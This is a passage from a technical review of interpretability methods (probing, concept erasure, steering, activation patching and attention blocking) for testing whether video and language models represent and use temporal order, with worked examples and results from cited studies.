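A drop can also be misleading, because shuffled clips jump from frame to frame in a way that ordinary video doesn't, and a model may produce unusual vectors for them. The probe could then fail even if it had never relied on order. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026), a study of automatic harm ratings for videos, addresses this problem by also testing clips with the frames reversed, which keeps all neighbouring frames together, or moved in blocks of two. The paper concludes that the ratings depend on order and direction, and that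 unnatural jumps do not account for the effect.

Alrasheed and colleagues made a related comparison with four video encoders. They rearranged whole segments of each clip in one test and shuffled all the frames in another. In every encoder, rearranging the segments was enough to cause most of the accuracy loss seen under full shuffling. Broken motion between neighbouring frames was therefore probably not the main cause, although rearranging segments also breaks that motion at a few points.

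Researchers must also decide whether to retrain the probe on the altered clips. If the probe is fixed, a drop in performance shows that that probe's answers depend on order. *W2Rep* (2026) tests fixed probes on ordered, reversed, shuffled and static clips, and warns that the results do not measure how much temporal order shaped what the encoder learned. Training and testing a probe on shuffled clips shows how well it can do without the original order.

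*Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) uses this second approach to identify people from how they shoot a basketball free throw. Shuffling reduced performance moderately when the video showed faces and clothing, but much more when it showed only silhouettes. Retraining on pooled vectors takes so little compute that it is usually worth running both versions.

### Random labels and simpler baselines

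Punzo and colleagues also retrained the attentive probe with the training labels shuffled within each pair or scene, then tested it against the true labels. V-JEPA's accuracy on individual MVP clips fell from 97.3% to 50.6%, which they take as evidence that the original score did not come from the probe's capacity or dataset artefacts.

The shuffled-label control can reveal an error in the pipeline, such as test labels leaking into training, but it doesn't show what the probe uses to predict the true labels. A probe trained on random labels has learned nothing that would help it predict the true ones, so it should score near chance however powerful it is. It would also score near chance if a slight rendering fault distinguished the impossible clips from the possible ones, because shuffling the labels breaks the link between the fault and the label.

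John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a more demanding control for language models in 2019. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same in training and testing. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising each word's label. If it does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real property, its success on the real property is weak evidence about the model.

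Two other useful controls are the same probe trained on a version of the model with random weights, and a separate classifier trained on the raw input. Random layers can preserve much of the input, so a probe may do well on a network that has learned nothing. *When, Not How Much* (2026), a study of rare events in time series, found that linear probes ranked events better than the models' own forecasts in 29 of 30 comparisons. Only the probes had been trained on event labels, so the study also trained the same kind of classifier on the forecasts and on the raw series to separate the benefit of the labels from that of the internal vectors.

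### Pooled probes on time-series models

Mavani and colleagues applied several of these baselines to Toto, which forecasts measurements from computer systems, such as response times and disk usage. An example can contain many parallel series, and the researchers averaged Toto's internal vectors across those series. The scores below are macro-F1, which weights every category equally and has a maximum of 1.

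A probe on Toto's internal vectors distinguished short from medium sampling intervals with a score of 0.766. The best model trained directly on the raw measurements scored 0.633, a probe on Toto with random weights scored 0.547, and a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.486. This is good evidence that training made the sampling interval easier to read from Toto's vectors. When predicting the type of system that produced the measurements, the probe scored 0.484 and the best raw-data model scored 0.482, so the vectors offered no clear advantage.

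The probe did much worse than the best raw-data model at predicting how many series an example contained, scoring 0.471 against 0.961. That raw-data model received the number directly, while an average over series doesn't explicitly include how many were averaged. Mavani and colleagues mention averaging as one of several possible causes.

None of these baselines reorders the measurements in time. The sampling result concerns a property of time series, but showing that Toto's vectors depend on the order of events would need a separate control.

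In *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025) used artificial series with a known trend, frequency or change in variance. They pooled the vectors at each layer of two models, Chronos and MOMENT, and trained linear probes to recover these quantities. The probes could typically recover most of them by the second layer, including the slope of a trend and the size of a sudden shift in level. Changes in variance became easier to recover in deeper layers. Frequencies and distortions of the time axis were the hardest to recover.

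Some of the early successes may require little computation from the model. MOMENT divides a series into patches of eight measurements and preserves their order within each patch. If a series rises steadily, every patch has the same upward slope, and so does the average patch. A probe could then recover the trend from the pooled vector even if the model never compared patches.

### Probes for the direction of time

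Studies of whether a model can tell forward from reversed video have mostly avoided averaging over time. Han and colleagues trained an attentive probe on all of an encoder's tokens, using short clips of people handling objects, and tested it on 424 clips from a different collection. The probe reached 88.8% with the larger of two V-JEPA encoders, close to the human score of 89.2%. With three encoders that mainly process individual frames, it stayed near 50%.

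One of those three was the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, at 50.7%. Sethuraman and colleagues got 73.1% with the same encoder, but their probe received the time steps in order and could weight the first differently from the last. Han and colleagues' probe can't do this because its weights depend only on the token vectors. The studies used different clips, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap also supports the suspicion that Sethuraman and colleagues' probe was itself comparing the time steps.

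Inside Qwen2.5-VL's language model, Sethuraman and colleagues switched to probing a single vector, that of the last visual token. The probe's accuracy was 66.2% at layer 3 and 67.9% at layer 9, then 51.4% at layer 18 and 53.0% at layer 26. They conclude that the language model gradually overrides the direction signal with priors about how events normally unfold. The information might also have moved to other tokens, or into a form that a linear probe can't use, a possibility they acknowledge. Overfitting may also have contributed, since the probe had 3,584 inputs, 2,200 training clips and no regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting).

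Han and colleagues' probe failed to detect information about direction that a video encoder's output must have contained. The probe scored 49.5% on the encoder, InternVideo2, after further training to align the encoder with language. Han and colleagues then connected the same frozen encoder to a language model through a module that kept the time steps separate, and trained the combined system to judge direction. It reached 68% to 73%, depending on how many tokens the module passed on.

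*ORDO* (2026) shows how to guard against a probe that compares time steps itself. The task was to tell whether motion in a clip was speeding up or slowing down. The model, Molmo2-8B, encodes each frame separately before passing the frames to its language model. The probe received one average per time step, in order, so it could in principle have compared them.

To check this, *ORDO* applies the same kind of probe to the features entering the language model, and the probe reached only 53%. After training designed to make the model use frame order, a probe on the video tokens inside the language model rose from at most 61% to 86%. Since the input features barely supported the distinction, the language model's layers must have made it easier to read. The experiment used only 164 clips, but it kept clips from the same source video in one fold, and the increase is large.

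### When a pooled probe is worth running

The best argument for pooled probes is that they take little compute. Running the largest V-JEPA 2.1 model on the MVP clips took Punzo and colleagues 5.7 GPU-hours, and they could reuse the stored vectors for every probe. Across four layers, the linear probes took 0.4 hours and the MLP probes 2.2 hours on an ordinary CPU machine. The attentive probes took 85.7 hours on an A100, a powerful GPU.

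Averaging also reduces storage. At that model's resolution, each clip produces 4,608 token vectors per layer, which averaging reduces to one. A researcher who starts with pooled probes therefore has time to repeat training runs, probe untrained models and retrain on shuffled clips, checks that are easy to skip when each probe takes a day.

Pooled probes also let researchers apply the same procedure to very different architectures, including models without a summary token, but the resulting rankings can depend on the type of probe. On IntPhys2, VideoMAE came last of the six models with the linear probe, at 31.4%, and first with the attentive probe, at 73.9%. A researcher who ran only the linear probe might have concluded that VideoMAE represented little about physics.

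A pooled probe can suggest where to intervene first. With the MLP probe, V-JEPA 2's score on MVP rose from 51.6% at a quarter of its depth to 86.3% at the final layer. Something useful evidently happens in between, so those layers are a sensible place to start. But the best layer can vary with the probe. For the 32-layer V-JEPA on IntPhys2, it was layer 32 with the linear probe, 24 with the MLP probe and 16 with the attentive probe.

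Suppose the pooled probe has passed every check. The data split is sound, the score falls when the frames are reordered, and results on reversed clips suggest that unnatural jumps don't explain the drop. Input order then affects the model's representation, but the checks don't identify the component responsible. Networks A and B from the door example have equal averages for every clip, including reversed and shuffled ones, so the probe's score falls by the same amount in both, even though a different head writes the signal in each. To identify the head, the researcher has to change something inside the network.

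## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A researcher should check whether the model uses a signal before looking for the heads that produce it, because a probe can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with the model's own task.

### Why an accurate probe can mislead

Belinkov warns that a probe can find information in a vector that has no effect on the model's output. In a 2021 experiment, Abhilasha Ravichander, Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. Knowing the property couldn't help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' vectors.

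A probe can also rely on a property that merely accompanies the one of interest. A probe for opening and closing doors, for example, might respond to brightness, because an open door lets in light. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when a probe could reach perfect accuracy using only the property of interest.

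A small example shows why. Suppose a layer holds one number $d$ for the door's direction, positive for closing, and another number $b$ for how dark the last frame is. The data contain equal numbers of four kinds of clip:

| Door | $d$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Closing | 1 | 1 |
| Closing | 3 | −1 |
| Opening | −1 | −1 |
| Opening | −3 | 1 |

A probe that uses $d$ alone classifies every clip correctly, and the nearest clips are at distance 1 from its decision boundary. The sign of $b$ is right for only half the clips, but a probe that uses $d + b$ also classifies every clip correctly. The sums are 2, 2, −2 and −2, so every clip is $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ from the boundary. Training methods that maximise the distance to the nearest clips therefore produce the $d + b$ probe. Logistic regression, the usual method for classification probes, moves towards the same solution if it trains long enough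 without regularisation on data that a line can separate.

Finally, the probe may compute the answer itself. If a vector contains the door's angle in the first and last frames, a probe can subtract one from the other even if the model never does. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on the model's input.

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) studied a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and instructions. They averaged its internal vectors over the image patches and trained probes to predict how the averaged input embedding would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. The best probes explained between 9% of the variance (one step ahead on one set of tasks) and 67% (thirty steps ahead on another). In every comparison, probes with access to internal vectors did better than probes that received only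 the input embeddings. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA contains a model of how its environment changes, and that the probes did not simply learn this themselves.

The comparison is good evidence that OpenVLA's layers make the change easier to predict. But a vector that indicated only where the arm was likely to move next would also help a probe predict the change, and such a vector would clearly be useful to OpenVLA for choosing arm movements. The comparison also can't show that OpenVLA uses a prediction of the scene to choose an action. Molinari and colleagues list mean pooling as a limitation because it kept them from running interventions.

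### Erasing the information

If a model uses a property, removing that property from its vectors should make it worse at its own task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure and applied it to BERT's predictions of words. They tested grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property and confirm that it beats the baseline.
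2. Remove the probe's direction from the vectors, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until the probe does almost no better than always giving the most common answer.
3. Run the rest of the model on the altered vectors and measure how well it does its own task.
4. Remove the same number of random directions from the original vectors and measure the task again.

For a probe with a single direction $w$, each removal in step 2 changes a vector $h$ to

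$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The altered vector has no component along $w$ and is otherwise unchanged. The repeated version is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Step 4 is necessary because removing many directions can damage a model regardless of what those directions contain.

BERT originally predicted 94.1% of the words correctly in this test. After Elazar and colleagues removed 264 directions that carried broad word classes, accuracy fell to 61.9%. Removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so the information about word class evidently mattered to BERT's predictions.

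A probe detected the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the most common answer. In this case, though, removing the information did not lower BERT's word accuracy, which was 94.0% on that dataset before the removal and 94.2% after. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end.

BERT could see the word it had to predict in this experiment. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about where phrases begin or end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, while random removal lowered it by 0.2 and 0.4. A finding that the model doesn't use a property may therefore hold only for the task tested. Across the six properties in the main experiment, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with importance (0.09), though six properties are too few to estimate a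 correlation well.

Elazar and colleagues also appended the true labels to the altered vectors and retrained the layers after them. For broad word classes, accuracy rose to 97.3%, above the original 94.1%, so the labels and the retraining gave the model extra help. The recovery is consistent with a clean removal but doesn't rule out other damage, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Mean projection and LEACE

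The weakness of the original method is clearest for grammatical relations, such as subject and object. INLP removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the loss came from the number of directions removed.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties and tried two replacements for INLP. Mean projection removes, for each class, the direction between the average vector of that class and the average of the others, without training a probe. For 12 word classes, it removes at most 12 directions, while INLP removed 240. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. The table gives BERT's word accuracy after each kind of removal, then after removing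 the same number of random directions.

| Method | Grammatical relations: targeted / random | Detailed word classes: targeted / random | Broad word classes: targeted / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, Elazar and colleagues | 7.1% / 12.3% | 12.3% / 56.5% | 61.9% / 89.7% |
| INLP, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
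| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the INLP experiment, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the results gave no evidence that BERT used either one. With the newer methods, random removal does almost no harm and targeted removal still lowers accuracy, which is much better evidence that BERT uses the properties. The apparent effect is also smaller, falling for grammatical relations from 87 percentage points with the original method to 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. These figures are better evidence of whether BERT uses a property than of how much it does.

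Better removal methods don't fully solve the problem of correlated properties. In the door example, INLP would first remove the direction $d + b$, which changes the darkness value from $b$ to $(b - d)/2$, or 0, −2, 0 and 2 for the four kinds of clip. Suppose the model only has to detect whether the last frame is dark, and never uses the door's direction. It can no longer do so for the half of the clips where this value is 0, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75% if it guesses on those. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had used the door's direction. Removing random directions would not expose the mistake in a network with hundreds of dimensions, because a random direction would hardly overlap with $b$.

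Mean projection avoids the mistake in this example. The average closing clip is $(2, 0)$ and the average opening clip is $(-2, 0)$, so the difference lies entirely along $d$. But if closing clips were darker on average, the averages would differ in $b$ too, and mean projection would remove some information about darkness. LEACE would as well, because darkness would then linearly predict the door's direction. The best remedy is to choose clips in which darkness and direction are unrelated.

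The opposite error is also possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that unchanged performance does not prove that a model does not use the removed information, because it may have another copy or another way to reach the same answer. A video model that loses the direction of play at one layer might recompute it in the next layer from the remaining frame content. All three removal methods target linear information, so an MLP could still use what remains in a nonlinear form.

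For a pooled probe, the researcher has to remove $w$ from the individual token vectors, which also removes it from the average, though the two operations are not equivalent. A signal that cancels in the average, like the earlier pair $s\,u$ and $-s\,u$, never reaches the probe, so it remains after the removal and the model may still use it.

Conversely, tokens may differ along $w$ in ways that cancel in the average. Removing $w$ from each token destroys these differences too, and the output may change because of information that the probe never used. A gentler test subtracts the average's component along $w$ from every token:

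$$\tilde h_t = h_t - \frac{\bar h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The new average has no component along $w$, but the differences between tokens stay the same. If only the harsher removal affects the output, the model probably depends on those differences, and the probe's accuracy on the average is weak evidence about what the model uses.

### Probes that find the wrong direction

A model may use a property even when the probe for it points in a direction the model ignores. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows how this happens with probes that predict a number, such as a year. It compares ordinary least squares, which only minimises prediction error, with ridge regression, which also penalises large weights.

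The difference is easiest to see if one describes the vectors along directions that are uncorrelated with one another. For a direction with variance $\sigma_i^2$ and covariance $c_i$ with the target, the probe's weight is

$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{\sigma_i^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Ordinary least squares sets $\lambda$ to zero. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target, while another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along a direction that hardly varies. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the weights are about 0.45 and 0.01. Some small covariance of this kind will appear by chance in almost any sample.

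Emneby and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-7B uses the direction their probes found, using the birth years of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. They trained the probes on the layer 8 vector at the last token of each name. They then took the vector for a person born in, say, the 1920s and replaced its value along the probe's direction with the value for someone born in the 1980s. If the model used that direction, its prediction for the first person should have moved towards the 1980s.

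Intervening with the unregularised probe barely changed the model's answer. The mean squared error, measured in decades against the second person's birth decade, was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The best ridge probe lowered the error to 7.1. A direction trained specifically to change the model's answer lowered it to 6.4, so the ridge probe came close to the best result available by this method. But the unregularised probe had predicted birth years much better than the ridge probe on the data used to fit them.

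Testing the Llama probes on new names would have given a warning about the unregularised probe, because its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 while the ridge probe's stayed near 0.28. Testing on new data gave no such warning in the paper's other experiment, on a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. The unregularised probe was about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on held-out sequences, yet changing the model's vectors along the unregularised probe's direction had virtually no effect.

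This also affects erasure. Someone who removed only the unregularised direction from Llama would probably see no change and might conclude that the model does not use birth year, although other directions in the same layer clearly affect its answer. Emneby and colleagues recommend trying several penalties and keeping the one whose probe has the most accurate effect on the output. Their evidence comes from one language model and one small network, and their mathematics covers regression on continuous targets. Most probes for the order of frames are classifiers, and the result has yet to be tested on them.

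### Steering along a probe's direction

Researchers who defend probing often point out that a probe's direction can be tested. In steering, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the model's vectors during a run and watch the output. Belinkov describes an early success from 2018, when Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's vectors. The model became better at sentences that test subject-verb agreement, and its general performance changed little. Barez and colleagues recommend probes mainly for finding hypotheses to test with interventions.

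The output measured has to be the model's own, though. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, steered VideoMAE with a probe on mean-pooled vectors. The probe distinguished possible from impossible events in IntPhys, the predecessor of IntPhys2. Of the network's 12 layers (numbered from 0), it was most accurate at layer 5, with 70.1%, hardly more than the 69.8% at layer 0. Alam scaled the probe's weights $w$ to a unit vector $v$ and added $\alpha v$ to every token. The average probability the probe gave test clips of being impossible rose from 0.595 to 1 when $\alpha$ was 5 and fell to about 0 when $\alpha$ was −5.

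These probabilities came from the layer-5 probe itself. If one adds $\alpha v$ to every token at layer 5, the average also shifts by $\alpha v$, and the probe's score before conversion to a probability changes by

$$w\cdot(\bar h + \alpha v) - w\cdot\bar h = \alpha\lVert w\rVert$$

This is true of any linear probe, including one trained on random labels, so the result is not evidence of how VideoMAE handles physics. Alam also found that adding the vector in layers 6 to 11 had no effect, and concludes that the relevant representation is in layer 5 and earlier. But the probe reads layer 5, which the network computes before those layers, so changing them could not have affected the probe's score.

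Adding the vector in layers 0 to 4 changed the score, even though the layers in between could have cancelled it. But the residual stream tends to carry an added vector forward, so only a comparison with random vectors of the same size would show whether this direction is special. A better experiment would be to steer the encoder and check whether VideoMAE's reconstructed patches depict impossible events more often. Alam proposes decoding the steered vectors as a next step.

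The Llama experiment is more convincing because it measured the model's own prediction of the next token. If steering changes such an output in the predicted way, later layers respond to the direction, but the model may not rely on it in ordinary runs. A large added vector can push the network into states that never occur naturally, and Barez and colleagues note that it may affect several features at once or work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk by copying values that occurred for real inputs.

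Steering tests whether a change along the direction is enough to alter the output, and erasure tests whether the model needs the information there. If a direction passes both tests on the model's own task, the model very likely uses it.

Even then, we don't know which heads the model uses. In networks A and B from the door example, adding a large enough multiple of the signal's direction $u$ to both frames makes both networks answer "closing", and erasing $u$ from both frames leaves both unable to answer. The two tests therefore can't show which network depends on head 1 and which depends on head 2.

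### Do the heads that encode time matter most?

In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) tested whether probing each head separately finds the important ones in seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They probed for the time horizon of a sentence, so their study concerns time as a concept in text, not the order of events.

Gupta and Shenk trained linear probes on the vector at the final token of each prompt. Some prompts contained a time phrase, such as one saying that a household should put money into savings "this afternoon" or "in five years". Others contained no words for time and only named an activity, such as covering utility costs or developing an estate plan. In every model, the probe at the best layer reached between 98.8% and 99.5% accuracy with both kinds of prompt. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance.

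Part of this success may come from the words themselves. In Gemma2-2B, the probe for prompts with time phrases was most accurate at layer 1 of 26, where the model has done little processing. The prompts without time phrases make this explanation less likely, but activities that take years may differ from short ones in other ways, such as how formal or abstract they sound.

The models were often much less accurate than the probes. Gupta and Shenk showed each model a few examples and asked it to label the same prompts "short" or "long". Pythia-12B correctly labeled 62.7% of the prompts with time phrases, compared with 99.0% for its probe and 50% for guessing. Prompting with a few examples may understate what a model can do, but we would expect this gap if the information is present and the model makes little use of it for this task.

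Gupta and Shenk then ranked every attention head by how well it encoded the horizon and by how much it affected the output. They measured encoding by training a probe on the head's output. They measured causal importance both by patching in the head's activation from a prompt with the other horizon and by ablating the head. The table gives the rank correlations for prompts with time phrases, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. It also shows how many of the ten best encoders were among the ten most important heads in patching, calculated from the published overlap scores.

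| Model | Encoding and patching | Encoding and ablation | Patching and ablation | Shared heads, with / without time phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1 / 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0 / 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0 / 3 |
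| Pythia-12B | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0 / 1 |

The correlations between encoding and importance range only from 0.04 to 0.31. These data support the claim that encoding is a poor guide to importance, but not Gupta and Shenk's stronger conclusion that "the heads that encode it are not the heads that use it".

Two lists of ten heads drawn at random from a model with $N$ heads share $10 \times 10 / N$ heads on average, which is 0.48 for Gemma2-2B (208 heads) and 0.06 for Qwen3-14B (1,600 heads). The two lists would have no head in common 60% of the time in Gemma2-2B and 94% of the time in Qwen3-14B. Unrelated rankings therefore normally produce lists that barely overlap, so a small overlap doesn't show that the best encoders are especially unimportant.

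The seven models together would have about 1.1 shared heads by chance for each kind of prompt. They had 1 with time phrases and 7 without them. The 7 is well above chance, so without time phrases the best encoders were somewhat more likely than other heads to matter.

The correlations also suggest a weak positive relationship between encoding and use. All 14 are above zero, and they would be negative if encoding and use were opposed. For 1,600 heads, two unrelated rankings would usually have a correlation within about 0.05 of zero, so the 0.20 between encoding and patching in Qwen3-14B is unlikely to be due to chance.

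Some of the weakness may come from how importance is measured. In Qwen3-14B, patching and ablation agree at only 0.23, barely more than encoding and patching do. In Pythia-12B, patching and ablation disagree slightly. No ranking can agree closely with both measures when they differ this much. Gupta and Shenk suggest that larger models spread the work over several partly redundant heads, in which case tests on single heads would underestimate the importance of many of them.

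The heads are also hard to rank by how well they encode the horizon. The median head's probe was between 93% and 98% accurate, depending on the model, so a head can encode the horizon very well and still miss the top ten. Gupta and Shenk checked that the top accuracies were not tied, but small differences between such high scores may not mean much. The important heads may well encode the horizon too, but it is hard to find them with probes because so many other heads also encode it.

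Gupta and Shenk also counted a head as part of a model's circuit if patching it lowered their measure by at least 0.01, and then varied this threshold. In six of the seven models, the mismatch between the best encoders and the circuit appeared at every threshold. Pythia-12B was again the exception. Its two groups overlapped substantially at thresholds below 0.005, and the mismatch appeared only above about 0.02. Lower thresholds make overlap more likely because they admit more heads, and even at 0.01 the circuit included more than a quarter of the model's heads.

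Gupta and Shenk read vectors at the final token, so their accuracies and correlations don't necessarily apply to probes on an average over tokens. They also ranked heads by how much each contributed along the horizon direction, which is relevant to pooled probes because it resembles splitting a pooled probe's score by head. For prompts with time phrases, none of the ten largest contributors was among the ten most important heads in any model. Chance would produce this result about a third of the time, so it doesn't prove that such contributions are useless. But anyone who uses them to decide which heads to ablate first should also ablate some randomly chosen heads to find out whether the ranking helps.

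## Intervening layer by layer

Qwen3-14B has 1,600 attention heads but only 40 layers, so researchers can save work by finding the layers that matter before testing individual heads. They make the same change at one layer after another and plot its effect on the output against depth. Copying a layer's whole state from another run shows where the network holds information that affects the output. Copying only the part along one direction shows how much of that effect the direction accounts for. Blocking attention between frames shows which layers need to pass information between them.

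### Patching the whole residual stream

Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, used full patching to find where video language models can still recover from shuffled frames. One run receives the frames in order and another receives them shuffled. At chosen layers, Rahman replaces each frame's vectors in the shuffled run with the same frame's vectors from the ordered run. The text stays as it was, and the remaining layers run normally.

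Qwen3-VL's architecture can interfere with such a patch because it adds features from the vision encoder inside each of the first three layers of the language model. If only the input to the first layer is patched, the following layers still add features from the shuffled frames. The patch may then seem to fail even if the ordered vectors would have been enough, so Rahman also patches all three layers together.

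If patching a layer changes the output, the copied vectors contain something the output depends on, but another layer may have computed it. What a head writes at layer 10 normally stays in the residual stream, so a patch at layer 21 copies it too. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) reports that swapping internal states in a video generator strongly influenced the outcome at certain middle layers, such as layer 21 in one example. This is good evidence that the information was present at layer 21, but weaker evidence that layer 21 computed it.

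The shape of the curve also depends on which positions the researcher copies. Copying every position makes the rest of the run identical to the donor run, so the effect is the same at every depth. Copying only the final position, where the model reads out its answer, usually has a larger effect in later layers, because after an early patch heads can still bring in information from the original run's other positions. At the last layer, the patch replaces the model's answer with the donor's. Copying only the video positions eventually has no effect, once the question tokens have collected the information needed for the answer.

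Gupta and Shenk patched the residual stream from prompts about long time horizons into prompts about short ones. In all seven language models, the effect on next-token probabilities grew with the depth of the patched layer. The rank correlation between effect and depth was at least 0.69 in every model and for both kinds of prompt, and at least 0.95 in most cases. They attribute the growth to late patches having fewer layers left to weaken them, and don't treat it as evidence about time. Patching every position would have produced the same effect at every layer, so they presumably patched only the final token, where they recorded their vectors.

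A patch at the final position can also copy the answer without the information that led to it. This complicates Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Before It Fades*, who compared the final token's vector when a clip runs forwards and backwards. They divided the size of the difference by the size of the forward vector, because vectors grow with depth:

$$\hat\tau_l = \frac{\lVert h_l^{\text{fwd}} - h_l^{\text{rev}}\rVert}{\lVert h_l^{\text{fwd}}\rVert}$$

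In three video language models, this ratio peaked in the middle-to-late layers and then declined. The peak was much smaller when the models were asked whether the clip was filmed indoors or whether a week has seven days. Shin and colleagues conclude that the peak reflects temporal information.

However, the correct answers to the temporal questions change when the clip runs backwards, while the answers to the control questions stay the same. A vector that contained only "yes" or "no" could therefore produce a similar pattern. One could check this by using pairs of clips that differ in an object's colour and asking about that colour. If the peak is just as high for these pairs, it isn't specific to time.

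Shin and colleagues also added the difference between the two vectors at the peak to later layers. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 73.4% to 75.6% on TempCompass, a benchmark of questions about events in short videos. Subtracting the difference lowered accuracy by 36.3 percentage points on questions about changing attributes and by 27.4 on the order of events, but by less than one point on actions and speed. The difference clearly affects the model's output, but subtracting it pushes the model towards its answer for the reversed clip. That should lower accuracy mainly on questions whose answers change when the clip is reversed, so this experiment also doesn't separate temporal information from the answer.

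### Patching along one direction

To copy less of the donor's state, one can patch only its component along a chosen direction. Gupta and Shenk subtracted the average short-horizon vector at each layer from the average long-horizon vector and scaled the result to length one. With this direction $\hat d$, the patched vector is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{short}} + \big(\langle h_{\text{long}},\hat d\rangle - \langle h_{\text{short}},\hat d\rangle\big)\,\hat d$$

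The angle brackets give a vector's component along $\hat d$. If that component is −2 in the short-horizon run and 3 in the long-horizon run, the patch adds $5\hat d$ and changes nothing perpendicular to $\hat d$.

Gupta and Shenk divided the effect of patching a single direction by the effect of the full patch. A ratio near one means the single direction reproduces almost the whole effect. In Pythia-12B and Gemma2-2B, the ratio fell with depth, with rank correlations between −0.86 and −1.00. In Qwen3-8B, it rose with depth for prompts that contained time phrases (0.83) and hardly changed for prompts without them (−0.10), so there was no general pattern.

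The ratio can fall even as the directional patch becomes more effective, because the full patch has a larger effect in later layers for mechanical reasons. In all four Qwen models, the effect of the directional patch kept growing with depth.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the directional patch had almost no effect at any layer, although the full patch worked normally. The directional patch changed the output by about $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$, compared with $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-1}$ in the other models. Gupta and Shenk suspect either an unusual encoding or a scaling error in their run, and they exclude Llama from their conclusions about the ratio. The directional patch alone could have suggested that Llama's output does not depend on the time horizon.

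A low ratio also doesn't show that the rest of the full patch's effect is unrelated to time, because a model can spread one property over many directions. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) tried to change a rolling ball's direction of motion as encoded in layer 8 of V-JEPA 2. They checked the result with a separate probe trained on other clips. Its reading was on average 82.9° from the target before the intervention, still more than 50° off after they changed the vectors along the directions of one to five probes, and 11.9° off when they used 20. Patching a single direction at this layer would therefore greatly understate how much information about motion that layer holds.

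### Blocking attention between frames

Neither kind of patching shows how the information got there. To find out whether it came from other frames, researchers block attention between frames in some layers but not others.

Blocking a few neighbouring layers at a time can reveal a group that the model needs, but information may bypass a narrow block. Kim and colleagues therefore blocked nine layers at a time. Blocking every layer up to a cutoff tests whether later layers can compensate, while blocking every layer above it tests whether the exchange of information is already complete. *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* blocks attention from the text to the video above a cutoff, so the text can attend to the video only in the early layers.

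In *Causality Matters*, Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) traced how temporal information moves through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose language model has 28 layers. They blocked attention in five layers at a time and measured the probability of the correct answer. Blocking attention between frames lowered this probability most around layer 10, by 4 to 6 percentage points. Blocking attention from the question to the frames lowered it most around layer 15, by more than 10 points on one type of task.

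The final position hardly needed direct access to the frames, but blocking its access to the question tokens lowered the probability by more than 40 points on two of the four task types. Shi and colleagues conclude that information first passes between the frames, then to the question tokens, and from there to the final position.

They also tested whether the later layers still needed the frames. Blocking attention between frames from layer 20 onwards left accuracy on TempCompass's multiple-choice questions at 66.5%, and removing the video tokens from those layers gave 66.6%. A probe on the average of the video tokens at layer 24 might be very accurate, but it would be reading vectors that the model doesn't need to answer these questions.

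*Video MLLMs Are Implicitly Early In-Fusion* describes a test of five models on 160 questions, with 16 frames per video. The researchers blocked attention between frames from the first layer up to a cutoff and counted how many answers stayed the same. The table also shows the result of hiding the video from the text in every layer, and the layer, excluding the last, where reversing the clip changed the frames' vectors most.

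| Model | Same answer, lower half blocked | Same answer, all layers blocked | Same answer, video hidden | Largest change from reversal |
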